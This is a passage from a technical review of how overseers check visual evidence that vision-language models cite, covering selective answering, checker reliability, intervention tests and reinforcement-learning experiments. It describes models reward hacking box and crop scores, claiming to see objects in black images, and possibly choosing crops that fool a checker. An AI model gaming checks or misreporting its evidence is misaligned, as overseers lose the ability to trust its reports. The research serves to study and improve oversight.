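In training, the localisation label came from the overlap between the crops and annotated boxes. Another vision-language model provided the coherence label by judging whether the crops and the final message agreed. People who repeated this judgement for 200 examples agreed with the model 92% of the time. All the training answers came from Pixel-Reasoner, a small open model. Rodriguez and Rohrbach then applied the selector unchanged to answers from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro.

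### Risk and coverage

The system gives an answer only if the selector's confidence reaches a threshold τ. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = answers given / all questions

risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 40 of the answers pass the threshold, and two of those 40 are wrong. Coverage is 40% and risk is 5%. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. Coverage at 5% risk is the highest coverage at any threshold that keeps risk at or below 5%.

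The table averages coverage over seven risk limits, from 1% to 30%. The ordinary selector is the same small model, trained only to predict whether an answer is right. V\* Bench asks about small details in large photographs, and HR-Bench uses very high-resolution images. MME-RealWorld-Lite includes diagrams, tables and aerial images. VizWiz has photographs and questions from blind people, and AdVQA has questions that people wrote to make models fail.

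| Model and test | Accuracy without crops | Accuracy with crops | Coverage without crops, ordinary selector | Coverage with crops, ordinary selector | Coverage with crops, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, V\* Bench | 71.8% | 85.9% | 21.8% | 61.0% | 70.8% |
| o3, HR-Bench | 72.1% | 82.0% | 33.3% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| o3, MME-RealWorld-Lite | 56.9% | 58.7% | 13.4% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| o3, VizWiz | 45.8% | 46.9% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 12.4% |
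| o3, AdVQA | 68.0% | 72.4% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, V\* Bench | 86.4% | 94.3% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, HR-Bench | 85.6% | 90.1% | 74.5% | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MME-RealWorld-Lite | 60.9% | 63.2% | 34.7% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, VizWiz | 44.1% | 43.6% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, AdVQA | 80.3% | 81.4% | 55.0% | 58.9% | 59.8% |

### Better answers or better checking?

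Crops affect these figures by letting the answering model zoom in and get more questions right, and they may also help the selector spot the remaining errors. The first effect can be large. In *LOCI*, Bousselham, Caron and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro crops of the relevant objects along with the full image, and its accuracy on V\* Bench rose from 83.8% to 98.2%.

More accurate answers raise coverage even if nobody checks them. With crops, o3 is wrong on 14.1% of V\* Bench, so it could answer every question and still stay within the error limits of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. That alone gives an average coverage of 4/7, or 57.1%. Without crops, it is wrong on 28.2% and meets only the 30% limit, for an average of 14.3%. The selector adds 7.5 points without crops and 13.7 points with crops and SIEVES, so most of the rise in coverage from 21.8% to 70.8% comes from better answers.

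The effect on checking is easier to see on MME-RealWorld-Lite and VizWiz, and for Gemini on AdVQA, because in these five rows answering everything would meet the same limits with or without crops, and accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points. Replacing the ordinary selector without crops with SIEVES changed coverage by −2.4 to +8.6 points, with an average gain of 3.9. Giving the ordinary selector crops changed coverage by an average of −0.2 points. Adding crops to the checker's input is apparently not enough, and the checker has to learn to judge them.

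In one VizWiz example, a blind user wanted to know the label of an object in the foreground, but o3's crop showed a can in the background. SIEVES withheld the answer. In another, it accepted Gemini's correct answer about a traffic light because the crop showed the green light.

SIEVES often added little at strict error limits. With at most 5% errors allowed, it let through only 1.7% of o3's answers on MME-RealWorld-Lite, compared with 1.1% for the ordinary selector without crops. At the same limit, it let through 95.0% of Gemini's answers on V\* Bench, but an untrained copy of the small model that simply judged whether each answer was correct let through 93.5%. V\* Bench has only 191 questions, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Across five runs, the share of o3's answers that SIEVES let through at the 5% limit had a standard deviation of 11.6 points.

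These coverage figures also depend on choosing the threshold after seeing which answers are right, which an overseer cannot do. In a stricter test, Rodriguez and Rohrbach set each threshold on separate data and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on all five tests. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2, and a withheld one 0. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, and the ordinary selector averaged 6.6. The advantage disappeared under some other penalties for wrong answers, and the researchers do not claim that a fixed threshold will keep the risk below a chosen limit on new material.

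An overseer can also compare repeated answers without access to the image. For o3 on V\* Bench, accepting answers that recurred across five attempts gave 81.3% coverage at 5% risk, compared with 23.1% for SIEVES. But this method takes about five times as much computation, and it gave no coverage on HR-Bench at 1% risk, where SIEVES gave 8.0%. It also cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

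The SIEVES selector sees the full image, so these results do not directly apply to an overseer who sees only crops. The selector can detect a better candidate outside the crop, or answer the question itself and compare the answers, but a crop-only checker can do neither.

### What the checker should see

Checkers can work from crops alone to produce coherence labels, as in SIEVES, or to filter training data, as in *ZoomGain* (2026). *ZoomGain* has two models answer the question from the crop ten times each, and keeps a proposed answer only if each model matches it at least six times. In one rejected example, the proposed answer gave a racing car's number as 3, but both models read it as 8 every time. This method is safer than asking the models whether the crop shows a 3, because they never see the proposed answer.

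LOCI provides direct evidence that hiding the first model's explanation helps the checker. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the locator, searches an image for evidence and submits crops. Another copy, the critic, decides whether the crops are sufficient or the locator must search again. Accuracy on V\* Bench was 89.2% with the locator alone and 92.7% with a critic that saw the question, the image and the crops. When the critic also read the locator's reasoning, accuracy fell to 87.2%, lower than with no critic. Bousselham and colleagues found that the locator's explanations could lead the critic to accept the wrong evidence. The two critics differ by only about ten questions, but the result fits the earlier finding that judges of text did best with quotations alone.

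A checker may also receive a pointer and ignore it. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, trained a small network to decide whether to accept a box that another system had chosen for a description. The training label recorded only whether the described object was somewhere in the image, so a box around the wrong object counted as acceptable if the right object was elsewhere. The network learned to detect whether the object was present instead of checking the box, and it did this less well than the vision-language model's own yes-or-no answer. When a benchmark altered descriptions so that they matched nothing, the yes-or-no answer rejected 87% to 91% of them and the trained network rejected 33% to 38%.

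Researchers often test whether an automatic judge uses an image by editing the image and seeing whether the verdict changes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that a judge that cannot resolve the edited detail gets the same low grounding score as one that never looks. An enlarged crop could help a judge that cannot resolve the detail, but not one that relies on the text.

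### Planted false claims

How often a checker accepts known falsehoods directly measures its soundness. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a 2-billion-parameter model turns an image into a list of facts, such as the objects in a photograph or the values in a chart. A program computes questions and answers from the list. The same model then checks each fact separately against the whole image, answering yes or no.

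The researchers gave five checkers 1,170 claims that the model had written and 247 false ones, made by changing a number or a label.

| Checker | Relation to the model that wrote the claims | Planted false claims accepted | Model's own claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | The same model | 1.2% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same family, larger | 1.6% | 93.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Different family, larger | 4.0% | 93.1% |
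| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Previous generation, larger | 0.4% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | Different family, similar size | 5.7% | 86.1% |

The system's own checker let through 3 of the 247 planted claims, and SmolVLM2 let through 14. SmolVLM2 also rejected more of the model's own claims than any other checker.

But planted errors are probably easier to catch than the model's own. People rated 87.6% of the facts correct after the model's training, up from 80.8% before. The checker rejected only 5.6% of the model's claims. If 12.4% of those claims were false, it caught at most 45% of the false ones (5.6/12.4). This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different samples, but it suggests that a checker can reject almost every altered number and still miss most of the model's own mistakes.

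Checking facts separately worked better than judging everything at once. When people reviewed the finished questions, they found that 94.4% of the answers computed from checked facts were right, compared with 82.2% of the answers that a model judge had accepted as a whole. However, the fact checks lowered completeness because they discarded 24% of the questions, while the model judge discarded 9%.

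### A checklist of visual premises

A wrong conclusion may come from faulty reasoning or from misreading the image. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, try to separate these when a judge scores a model's solution step by step:

1. The model states which visual fact each step relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or states that the step relies on none. These statements form the checklist.
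2. A separate model reads the image once and lists the measurements, relations and parts it finds.
3. A program compares each statement on the checklist with this list and gives it a support score p between 0 and 1.
4. The program combines the M support scores into one reliability score, r = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M), leaving aside a small constant that prevents errors at zero.
5. If r is low, the system moves the scores of all steps that rely on the image towards neutral.

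A single bad premise lowers r sharply. If three premises score 0.95 and one scores 0.01, r is about 0.30, although the ordinary average of the four scores is 0.72.

The checklist's statements have no coordinates, so this tests explicit claims rather than pointers. Wang and colleagues measured how well judges identified correct and incorrect steps, using macro-F1, which weights both equally.

| Judge | Alone | With the checklist system |
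|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 |

The overall scores rose, but some scores on individual problem sets fell by up to 2.3 points. It is also unclear how much the checklist contributed. These judges scored each step +1 or −1, and multiplying such a score by a positive number cannot change its sign. If the verdict is the sign, the gains must come from the list of extracted facts, which the judges also received.

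Wang and colleagues also trained their own judge, which scored 67.5 with the image and the extracted facts. It scored 54.9 with the facts alone and 48.2 with neither. The facts therefore helped a judge that lacked the image, but closed only about a third of the gap between having neither and having both. In another test, the researchers deleted facts from the list and the score fell to 35.8, far below the 62.1 for a judge that had the image and no facts. The judge may have taken a missing fact as evidence against the step.

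The checklist's weak point is that the model writes it. If the model marks a step as needing no visual fact, it goes unchecked and its score is not reduced, even if the step relies on the image.

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) had the judge itself list what it observed and verify claims before giving a score. Without training, this raised accuracy by 3.8 points for comparing image edits and 1.7 points for comparing answers that required reasoning.

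### Errors that the checker and the model share

Suppose a checker misses 20% of a model's false claims. If a second checker has the same miss rate, the two together miss 4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when both miss the same claims. A copy of the original model used as a checker is likely to share the model's errors, because whatever led the model to report a harness that isn't there may lead the copy to report one too.

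Heakl and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing the verdicts of the five checkers. Agreement depended more on size than on family. The two 8-billion-parameter checkers, from different families, agreed with each other more than the 2-billion-parameter checker agreed with the larger one from its own family. The researchers conclude that an independent check needs a larger model, not just one from another family. However, agreement mostly reflects claims that every competent checker gets right, so comparing verdicts cannot reveal whether the two large checkers also make the same mistakes, as the ten models that overlooked missing parts did.

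How often the checkers disagreed also depended on the type of claim. Among the claims that the system's own checker accepted, at least two other checkers rejected 26.7% of those about arrows in diagrams and 8.3% of those about chart values, but none of those about whether an object exists. An overseer could use such disagreements to decide which claims a person should check.

Taking more crops of the same scene does not make a checker independent. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) warns that a model can repeat the same mistake on every crop if the mistake comes from its expectations instead of the image.

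The checker's size also mattered in a system that checks citations, most of them to text. Rao, Raza and Ramachandram (2026), in *CaVe-VLM-CoT*, report that a checker with 8 billion parameters reached the correct verdict 9.9% of the time and one with 32 billion did so 52.5% of the time. Even the larger checker was right only about half the time, so an overseer learns little from knowing that a second model checked something unless that model's error rate has been measured.

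### The arithmetic of spot checks

Pointers make each check cheaper, but an overseer may still have time for only a few. Suppose a report contains 200 claims, 10 of them false, and the overseer checks 20 at random. The chance that all 10 false claims are among the 180 unchecked ones is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

The overseer therefore has about a 66% chance of checking at least one false claim. The calculation is like the one for sampling tiles to test an absence, except that the overseer samples claims instead of places.

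This assumes that the checker recognises every false claim it sees. If it misses a third of them, independently, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 50%, and the overseer would need about 30 checks to get back to 66%. Figures from Heakl and colleagues suggest that a checker catches at most 45% of a model's own mistakes. At that rate, 20 checks would catch at least one false claim only about 37% of the time. Repeating a check with the same model would not help if it misses the same claims again.

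Catching one false claim matters most if the overseer then rejects the report or reviews all of it. If the overseer only deletes the claims that fail, 20 random checks with a perfect checker remove one of the 10 false claims on average.

An automatic checker can instead check all 200 claims. If it misses a third of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, it will reject about 6.7 false claims and 9.5 true ones. A person who then reviews the crops for these roughly 16 claims would find far more errors than by checking 20 random claims, for slightly less work. But about three false claims would remain among the 184 that the checker accepted. To find out whether the checker misses false claims, the person also has to check some accepted ones, and a random sample of 20 would include a false claim only about 29% of the time.

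## Intervention tests of whether models use the evidence they cite

Even a perfect checker cannot tell whether the model relied on the crop it cites. Most published experiments on this question test small open models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering. They use V\* Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs.

### Right answers with the wrong crop

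Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, examined two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They gave GPT-4o the question and one crop at a time, and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object the question mentioned. An answer passed if GPT-4o judged that at least one of its crops clearly showed such an object. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers passed, and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

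The rule is lenient because some questions concern two objects, such as whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle, and a crop of the bicycle alone would pass. But GPT-4o may overlook a small object, and an answer given without any crop counts as a failure. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label a sample of the models' first crops, whether or not the final answer was right. The labellers found the object in 66% of DeepEyes's crops and 52% of Pixel-Reasoner's, so GPT-4o's judgements were probably roughly accurate.

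The measure that Hou and colleagues call faithfulness tests whether the model looked in the right place. If no crop shows the object, the model cannot have read the object's colour from a crop, but even when a crop does show it, the model may have ignored the crop.

Liu and colleagues applied their stricter tests of relevance and sufficiency to the same two models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The figures below are percentages on V\* Bench.

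| Model and type of question | Correct answers | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, attribute of one object | 90.4 | 75.7 | 85.4 |
| DeepEyes, relation between objects | 86.8 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, attribute of one object | 90.1 | 35.1 | 45.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, relation between objects | 83.3 | 12.5 | 34.7 |

DeepEyes usually makes one crop, which covers 0.7% of the image on average and so rarely contains two objects that are far apart. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's judgements on V\* Bench, but they judged 37% of Pixel-Reasoner's crops relevant overall, compared with 26% for GPT-4o.

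### Swapping the crop

To test whether the crops affected the answers, Liu and colleagues changed either the crops or the written reasoning and let the model answer again. They defined two effects:

visual effect = accuracy with swapped crops − accuracy with the original crops

textual effect = accuracy with altered reasoning − accuracy with the original reasoning

To measure the visual effect, they kept the text and replaced each crop with a region that barely overlapped it (IoU below about 0.1). To measure the textual effect, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the reasoning, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with p-values in brackets.

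| Model and test | Visual effect | Textual effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V\* Bench | −1.1 (0.69) | −13.1 (0.0001) |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V\* Bench | −1.6 (0.38) | −8.2 (0.0001) |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −0.8 (0.24) | −13.3 (<0.0001) |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −0.1 (1.00) | −4.5 (<0.0001) |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | +0.1 (1.00) | −9.0 (<0.0001) |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −0.6 (0.61) | −3.2 (0.004) |

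The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If swapping crops made no systematic difference, both directions would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. DeepEyes's result on V\* Bench is consistent with four answers becoming wrong and two becoming right. The probability that six coin tosses split at least that unevenly is 2 × (1 + 6 + 15)/64 ≈ 0.69.

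Those six changes among 191 questions give a rough 95% interval from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.5, so despite the high p-value, the data rule out only a large average effect, not a small one. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the object inside them, also changed accuracy on V\* Bench by about a point or less.

### Why a small effect is hard to interpret

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning. But the full image stays in the model's context, so the model can still answer from it when the crop is wrong. A small effect from altering the visual evidence therefore shows only that the model did not need the crop. The crop may still have been accurate, and the model may still have used the object in the full image.

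Many of these questions do not require a crop. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, found that DeepEyes answered 83.3% of V\* Bench correctly both with and without its cropping tool. The model often writes an answer before it crops. When asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green and chose that option before calling the tool. Zhao and colleagues found that its reasoning contained an answer before the first crop on 88.0% of questions, and that 95.2% of those answers matched its final answers. Pixel-Reasoner answered before cropping on only 21.8% of questions, so there must be other reasons why it did not need the crop.

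The comparison between text and crops is also uneven, because the altered text gives a specific wrong answer, while a swapped crop usually just fails to show the object. A comparable visual change would be a crop in which the green cart looks red. The figures therefore don't show that DeepEyes relies twelve times as much on text as on crops.

Keeping the text fixed can also hide the effect of swapping crops. When a model crops several times, the reasoning it writes after one crop may describe what that crop showed. Wang and colleagues point out that replaying this reasoning alongside swapped crops leaks information from the originals.

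To find out whether the model used the region at all, a researcher has to hide it in the full image as well. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) does this as part of a training method. It masks the relevant region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's response, it then calculates

Dₜ = KL(pₜ ∥ p̃ₜ)

where pₜ and p̃ₜ are the model's probabilities for that token with the original and the masked image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. A high value marks a token that depended on the region. An auditor could apply the same measure to whatever region a model cites, and mask an equally large region elsewhere as a control. The removal of cited frames in the Open-o3-Video study was a test of this type, but its sample was too small to settle the question.

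### Crops that models need and crops that they ignore

Wang and colleagues avoided the leak by swapping crops while the model was still working. Whenever the model requested a crop, the tool instead returned a random region of the same shape, and the model could respond to it. The table gives accuracy on V\* Bench. For the last column, the researchers made three of the models answer after using all 12 tool calls.

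| Model | No crops | Genuine crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner again did about as well with random crops as with the ones they requested. The other three models did far worse with random crops, so the finding that models ignore their crops does not hold for every model. Part of the drop occurred because these models often detected that a crop did not match their request, repeated the request and ran out of calls without answering.

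Even when forced to answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11 points lower with random crops than with no crops, so the random crops must have distracted or misled it besides lacking the evidence. Its total loss when random crops replace genuine ones therefore overstates how much it needs the genuine crops, which raise its accuracy by only 6.9 points over answering without crops.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops on the model's preference among the answer options. They took the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one, and called the difference the probability gap. The visual evidence gain of a crop is

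gap after the genuine crop − gap after a random crop

with the earlier reasoning and the request for the crop held fixed. In DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.41 after a genuine crop, but it also rose by 0.36 after a random one. Most of the increase came from the act of cropping, and the content of the crop added only 0.05. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap rose by 0.20 after a genuine crop and hardly at all after a random one.

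A gain near zero can mean that the model ignored the crop or that it was already sure of the answer. To separate these cases, the researchers looked at the gap before each crop. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was already above 0.95 for 64% of crops, which contributed almost nothing. The other crops had an average gain of 0.55, so this model uses the crops it needs but also requests many that it doesn't. In DeepEyes, the gap was above 0.95 for only 37% of crops. About three-quarters of the rest had a gain of less than 0.01, so DeepEyes ignores most of its crops even when it is unsure.

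All of these models are open and fairly small. The measure needs the model's probabilities, so Wang and colleagues could not apply it to closed models such as OpenAI's o3.

### Black images and attention shares

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model's description of a crop matches the crop. They replaced the first crop with one centred on the object in question, a random crop without the object, or a black image. A judge model then read the next part of the response and judged whether it claimed the object was visible. Human annotators agreed with 95.6% of the judge's decisions on replaced crops.

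The table compares the results with two other measures, all on V\* Bench. Hou and colleagues trained CodeV with a reward for useful crops, and FaithTwI is Zhao and colleagues' model. The last column comes from Hou and colleagues, who replaced all of a model's crops with random ones and counted every change in the final answer.

| Model | Claims to see the object in a random crop | Claims to see it in a black image | Denies seeing it in a crop that shows it | Attention on the first crop | Final answer changes with random crops |
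|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 95.1% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 7.7% | |

DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner nearly always reported that the object was visible even when the image was black. An overseer should therefore give no weight to a sentence such as "the enlarged crop confirms that the glove is rubber" unless somebody else checks the crop. CodeV usually gave the opposite answer, reporting no object when one was in the centre of the crop. It often crops again after such a report, but the second crop does not show that it examined the first.

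For each token it writes, the model distributes attention weights that sum to 1 over all the earlier tokens, including those that represent the image and the crop. Zhao and colleagues measured the share that went to the first crop, averaged over the model's layers, its attention heads (components that each compute their own weights), and all the tokens in the response to that crop. They interpret FaithTwI's higher share as a sign that it relies more on the crop.

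Attention weights are weaker evidence than an intervention because they show that information could pass from the crop to the response, but not that a different crop would have changed the response. The two measures rank the models in the table differently. Pixel-Reasoner gives its crops more than five times as much attention as CodeV does, but replacing the crops changes Pixel-Reasoner's answers only about a ninth as often as CodeV's.

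Averaging attention across heads can also hide a few heads that contribute most to the answer. A large crop may receive more attention because more tokens represent it. Pixel-Reasoner's crops cover about 10% of the image on average, compared with 0.7% for DeepEyes. Attention can also be trained directly, as in *Faithful-MR1*, which trains a special token to place 80% of its attention on the relevant region. A high share of attention in such a model partly reflects that training target, so an auditor would still need to mask the region and see whether the answer changes.

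### Whether a pointer has to be faithful

An overseer who wants to check a single claim can argue that it doesn't matter whether the model relied on the evidence it cites. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it years later, and a referee can check the proof without asking what led to the guess. Similarly, the overseer can check the box around the harness on the building site even if the model drew it after deciding on the answer.

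The results for DeepEyes show that a crop can help a checker without helping the model. On questions about an attribute of one object, swapping the model's crops changed its accuracy by less than a point. Yet a judge that saw only the original crops could answer correctly in 85% of cases. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship across models and tasks between accuracy and how relevant or sufficient the crops were.

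But a crop differs from a valid proof in two ways. A wider view can overturn what the crop suggests, as with the half-fenced shaft, and a model that has already chosen its answer can search for whichever crop will convince the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly sees a harness in 1% of tiles that contain none. A false claim that cites one arbitrary tile then passes 1% of the time. If the image has 400 such tiles and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one tile would fool it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%, and a model that could predict those errors would cite that tile. Evidence found after the answer is chosen can therefore settle a single claim only if the checker is reliable and the crop includes the necessary context.

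The case for requiring faithful pointers is stronger when the overseer wants to predict future answers. Suppose a model reports a harness for every worker on a scaffold without looking, and 95% of the workers on a site wear one. An overseer who checks every crop will catch the false reports, so the shortcut does little harm. An overseer who checks a random sample and trusts the rest will correctly estimate that about 5% of the reports are wrong. That estimate holds however the model reaches its answers, but only while the inputs stay similar. On a new site where 60% of workers wear harnesses, the same model would be wrong 40% of the time, and it would miss every worker without one. Masking the harnesses in images from the first site would have revealed the problem, because the model would still have reported them.

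There is little direct evidence that models that rely more on the relevant region do better on new images. *Faithful-MR1* reports results on DynaMath, which counts a problem as solved only if the model answers ten visual variants correctly. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model solved 26.8%, compared with 22.2% for the same base model after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. But the model's accuracy also rose on most other tests, so the gain may reflect better reasoning in general.

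Whether a system used the evidence it cites matters most when an overseer wants to know why it made a decision. In the census experiment with Merlin and Arthur, the fields Merlin showed were genuine but did not reveal that the classifier was selecting by sex. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know which information determined the decision, and citing a true fact that the classifier did not use can hide that information.

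An overseer who cannot see the image can still test whether a model relies on its crops, provided they control the cropping tool. They have the tool occasionally return a black image or a random region instead of the requested crop, then check whether the model still claims to have found its evidence. This also works with closed models. However, a model can easily recognise a black image as a fault. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black images, about twice its score with random crops, and in one case it apologised for a technical problem and answered from the full image. A random region is harder to recognise as a fault but may contain the object by chance, so the tool should choose regions that do not overlap the model's box.

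## Training experiments: how models game automatic checks of pointers

Liu et al. and Hou et al. both argue that models ignore crops because of how they were trained. Developers rewarded correct answers and sometimes the use of a zoom tool, but not crops that showed the right thing. Adding an automatic check of the pointer to the reward would push the model towards whatever passes the check, which may not be what the developers wanted.

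Most of the experiments below use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several responses to the same question, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward r. The program then computes

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and adjusts the model so that responses with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Nothing else about a response enters this formula. If a box around the whole image earns more than a careful box, training makes boxes around the whole image more common. Researchers call this reward hacking: the reward rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure.

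If every response in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group, so developers prefer a graded score such as IoU to a test that accepts only a perfect box. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, the IoU reward for boxes around described objects rose from 0.321 to 0.881 in 44 steps, then settled at 0.790 by step 84. The guide also warns of a small loophole. If a model writes a box whose left edge is to the right of its right edge, a program that doesn't check for this computes a negative area and returns a meaningless reward.

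### Too many boxes

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to look for listed objects in an image and write a labeled box for each one it found. Some of the listed objects were not in the image. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score that normally rises as a model finds more objects and falls as it adds false boxes.

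The official program for computing mAP ignores any category that does not occur in the annotations. When it evaluated a single image without an umbrella, a false box labelled "umbrella" did not lower the score. The model learned to report every category on the list, and its answers became much longer and full of duplicate boxes.

Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a penalty for length:

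reward = min(1, L_true / L_pred) × mAP

Here L_true is the number of annotated boxes and L_pred is the number the model wrote. If an image contains three objects and the model writes 30 boxes, it keeps a tenth of the reward.

The table shows results on everyday photographs and, in the last column, on a harder detection test. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the model found.

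| Version | mAP | Precision | Recall | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Rewarded for mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Rewarded for mAP with the length penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training without the penalty made the model worse on every measure. The loophole did not help because each category occurs somewhere in the full test set, so the program counted the false boxes. With the penalty, the model began to reason about which objects were present before drawing boxes.

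Shen and colleagues note that the penalty makes the model more cautious, which can slightly reduce recall. This matters to an overseer who needs an exhaustive report, because a cautious model may leave out a worker it is unsure about.

*SpatialThinker* (Batra, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem under a stricter rule. Its model lists the relevant objects, with their boxes and relations, before it answers a question. A program paired the model's objects with the annotated ones, using each object at most once, and averaged the overlap over the pairs. The program did not penalize unpaired boxes, and every extra box was another chance of a good match, so the model listed far too many boxes.

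The researchers added a reward for the right number of objects:

max(0, 1 − |N_pred − N_true| / N_true)

With five annotated objects, listing eight gives a count score of 0.4, and listing ten or more gives zero. Listing extra objects is a poor strategy because of the weights in the total reward, where the count score is worth at most 0.14 and overlap at most 0.20. Listing eight objects instead of five lowers the reward by 0.6 × 0.14 ≈ 0.08, so the model gains only if its average overlap rises by more than 0.42. Listing ten or more loses the full 0.14, which takes a rise of more than 0.7 to recover. Batra and colleagues also gave the overlap reward only for correct answers, because otherwise the model improved its boxes at the expense of its answers.

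### Boxes that are too large

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that expand a box to the whole image or shrink it to a single pixel to inflate their hit rate. Both extremes exploit one-sided scores. A box around the whole image gets a perfect IoGT, and a single pixel inside the target gets a perfect score if the check measures only how much of the pointer lies on the target.

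Liu and colleagues tested what happens when training rewards sufficient crops but not small ones. They trained four versions of a model from the same starting point. All four earned rewards for correct answers in the right format, and three also earned a reward connected with cropping. During training, a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judged whether the crops were sufficient. The full reward was

answer + format + ½ × s × m

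where s is 1 if the crops are sufficient and 0 otherwise. The term m is the average amount of cropped image in the group divided by the amount in this response, up to a maximum of 2. A response with half the average amount therefore gets twice the reward for its crops as an average one. Since the formula multiplies the two terms, a small crop that lacks the evidence earns nothing.

The table gives the results on V\* Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge of relevance and sufficiency.

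| Extra reward | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops | Total area cropped, as a share of the image | Crops per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 28.8% | 15% | 1.43 |
| For using the zoom tool | 3.7% | 7.9% | 8% | 0.99 |
| For sufficient crops | 25.7% | 58.1% | 199% | 2.00 |
| For sufficient and small crops | 61.3% | 75.9% | 4% | 1.00 |

Without the term for size, the model cropped roughly the whole image, twice. These crops scored high on sufficiency in training, but GPT-4o could answer only 58.1% of the questions from them, probably because a crop of the whole image doesn't enlarge the small details in V\* Bench questions. Such crops also wouldn't protect the privacy of the people in the photograph or help an overseer find the evidence.

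Models do not always learn to exploit such a loophole. *MedForge* (2026) describes a detector of forged medical images trained with a reward that depended on how much of the forged area its boxes covered, a measure much like IoGT. On 20,000 forgeries that the detector caught, training improved the boxes' IoU and did not produce huge boxes. The paper acknowledges that the reward still permits oversized boxes and suggests a penalty on area.

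One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces, so a model that never tries large crops cannot learn that they earn reward. Hou and colleagues rely on this when they train CodeV. They first have it imitate examples in which large, uninformative crops are rare, so that it starts with a habit of cropping closely.

### Crops for show

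In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the version rewarded for using the zoom tool produced the worst crops. It made about one crop per answer, but only 7.9% of its crops were sufficient, compared with 28.8% for the version that got no reward for cropping. The reward was the same whatever region the model cropped.

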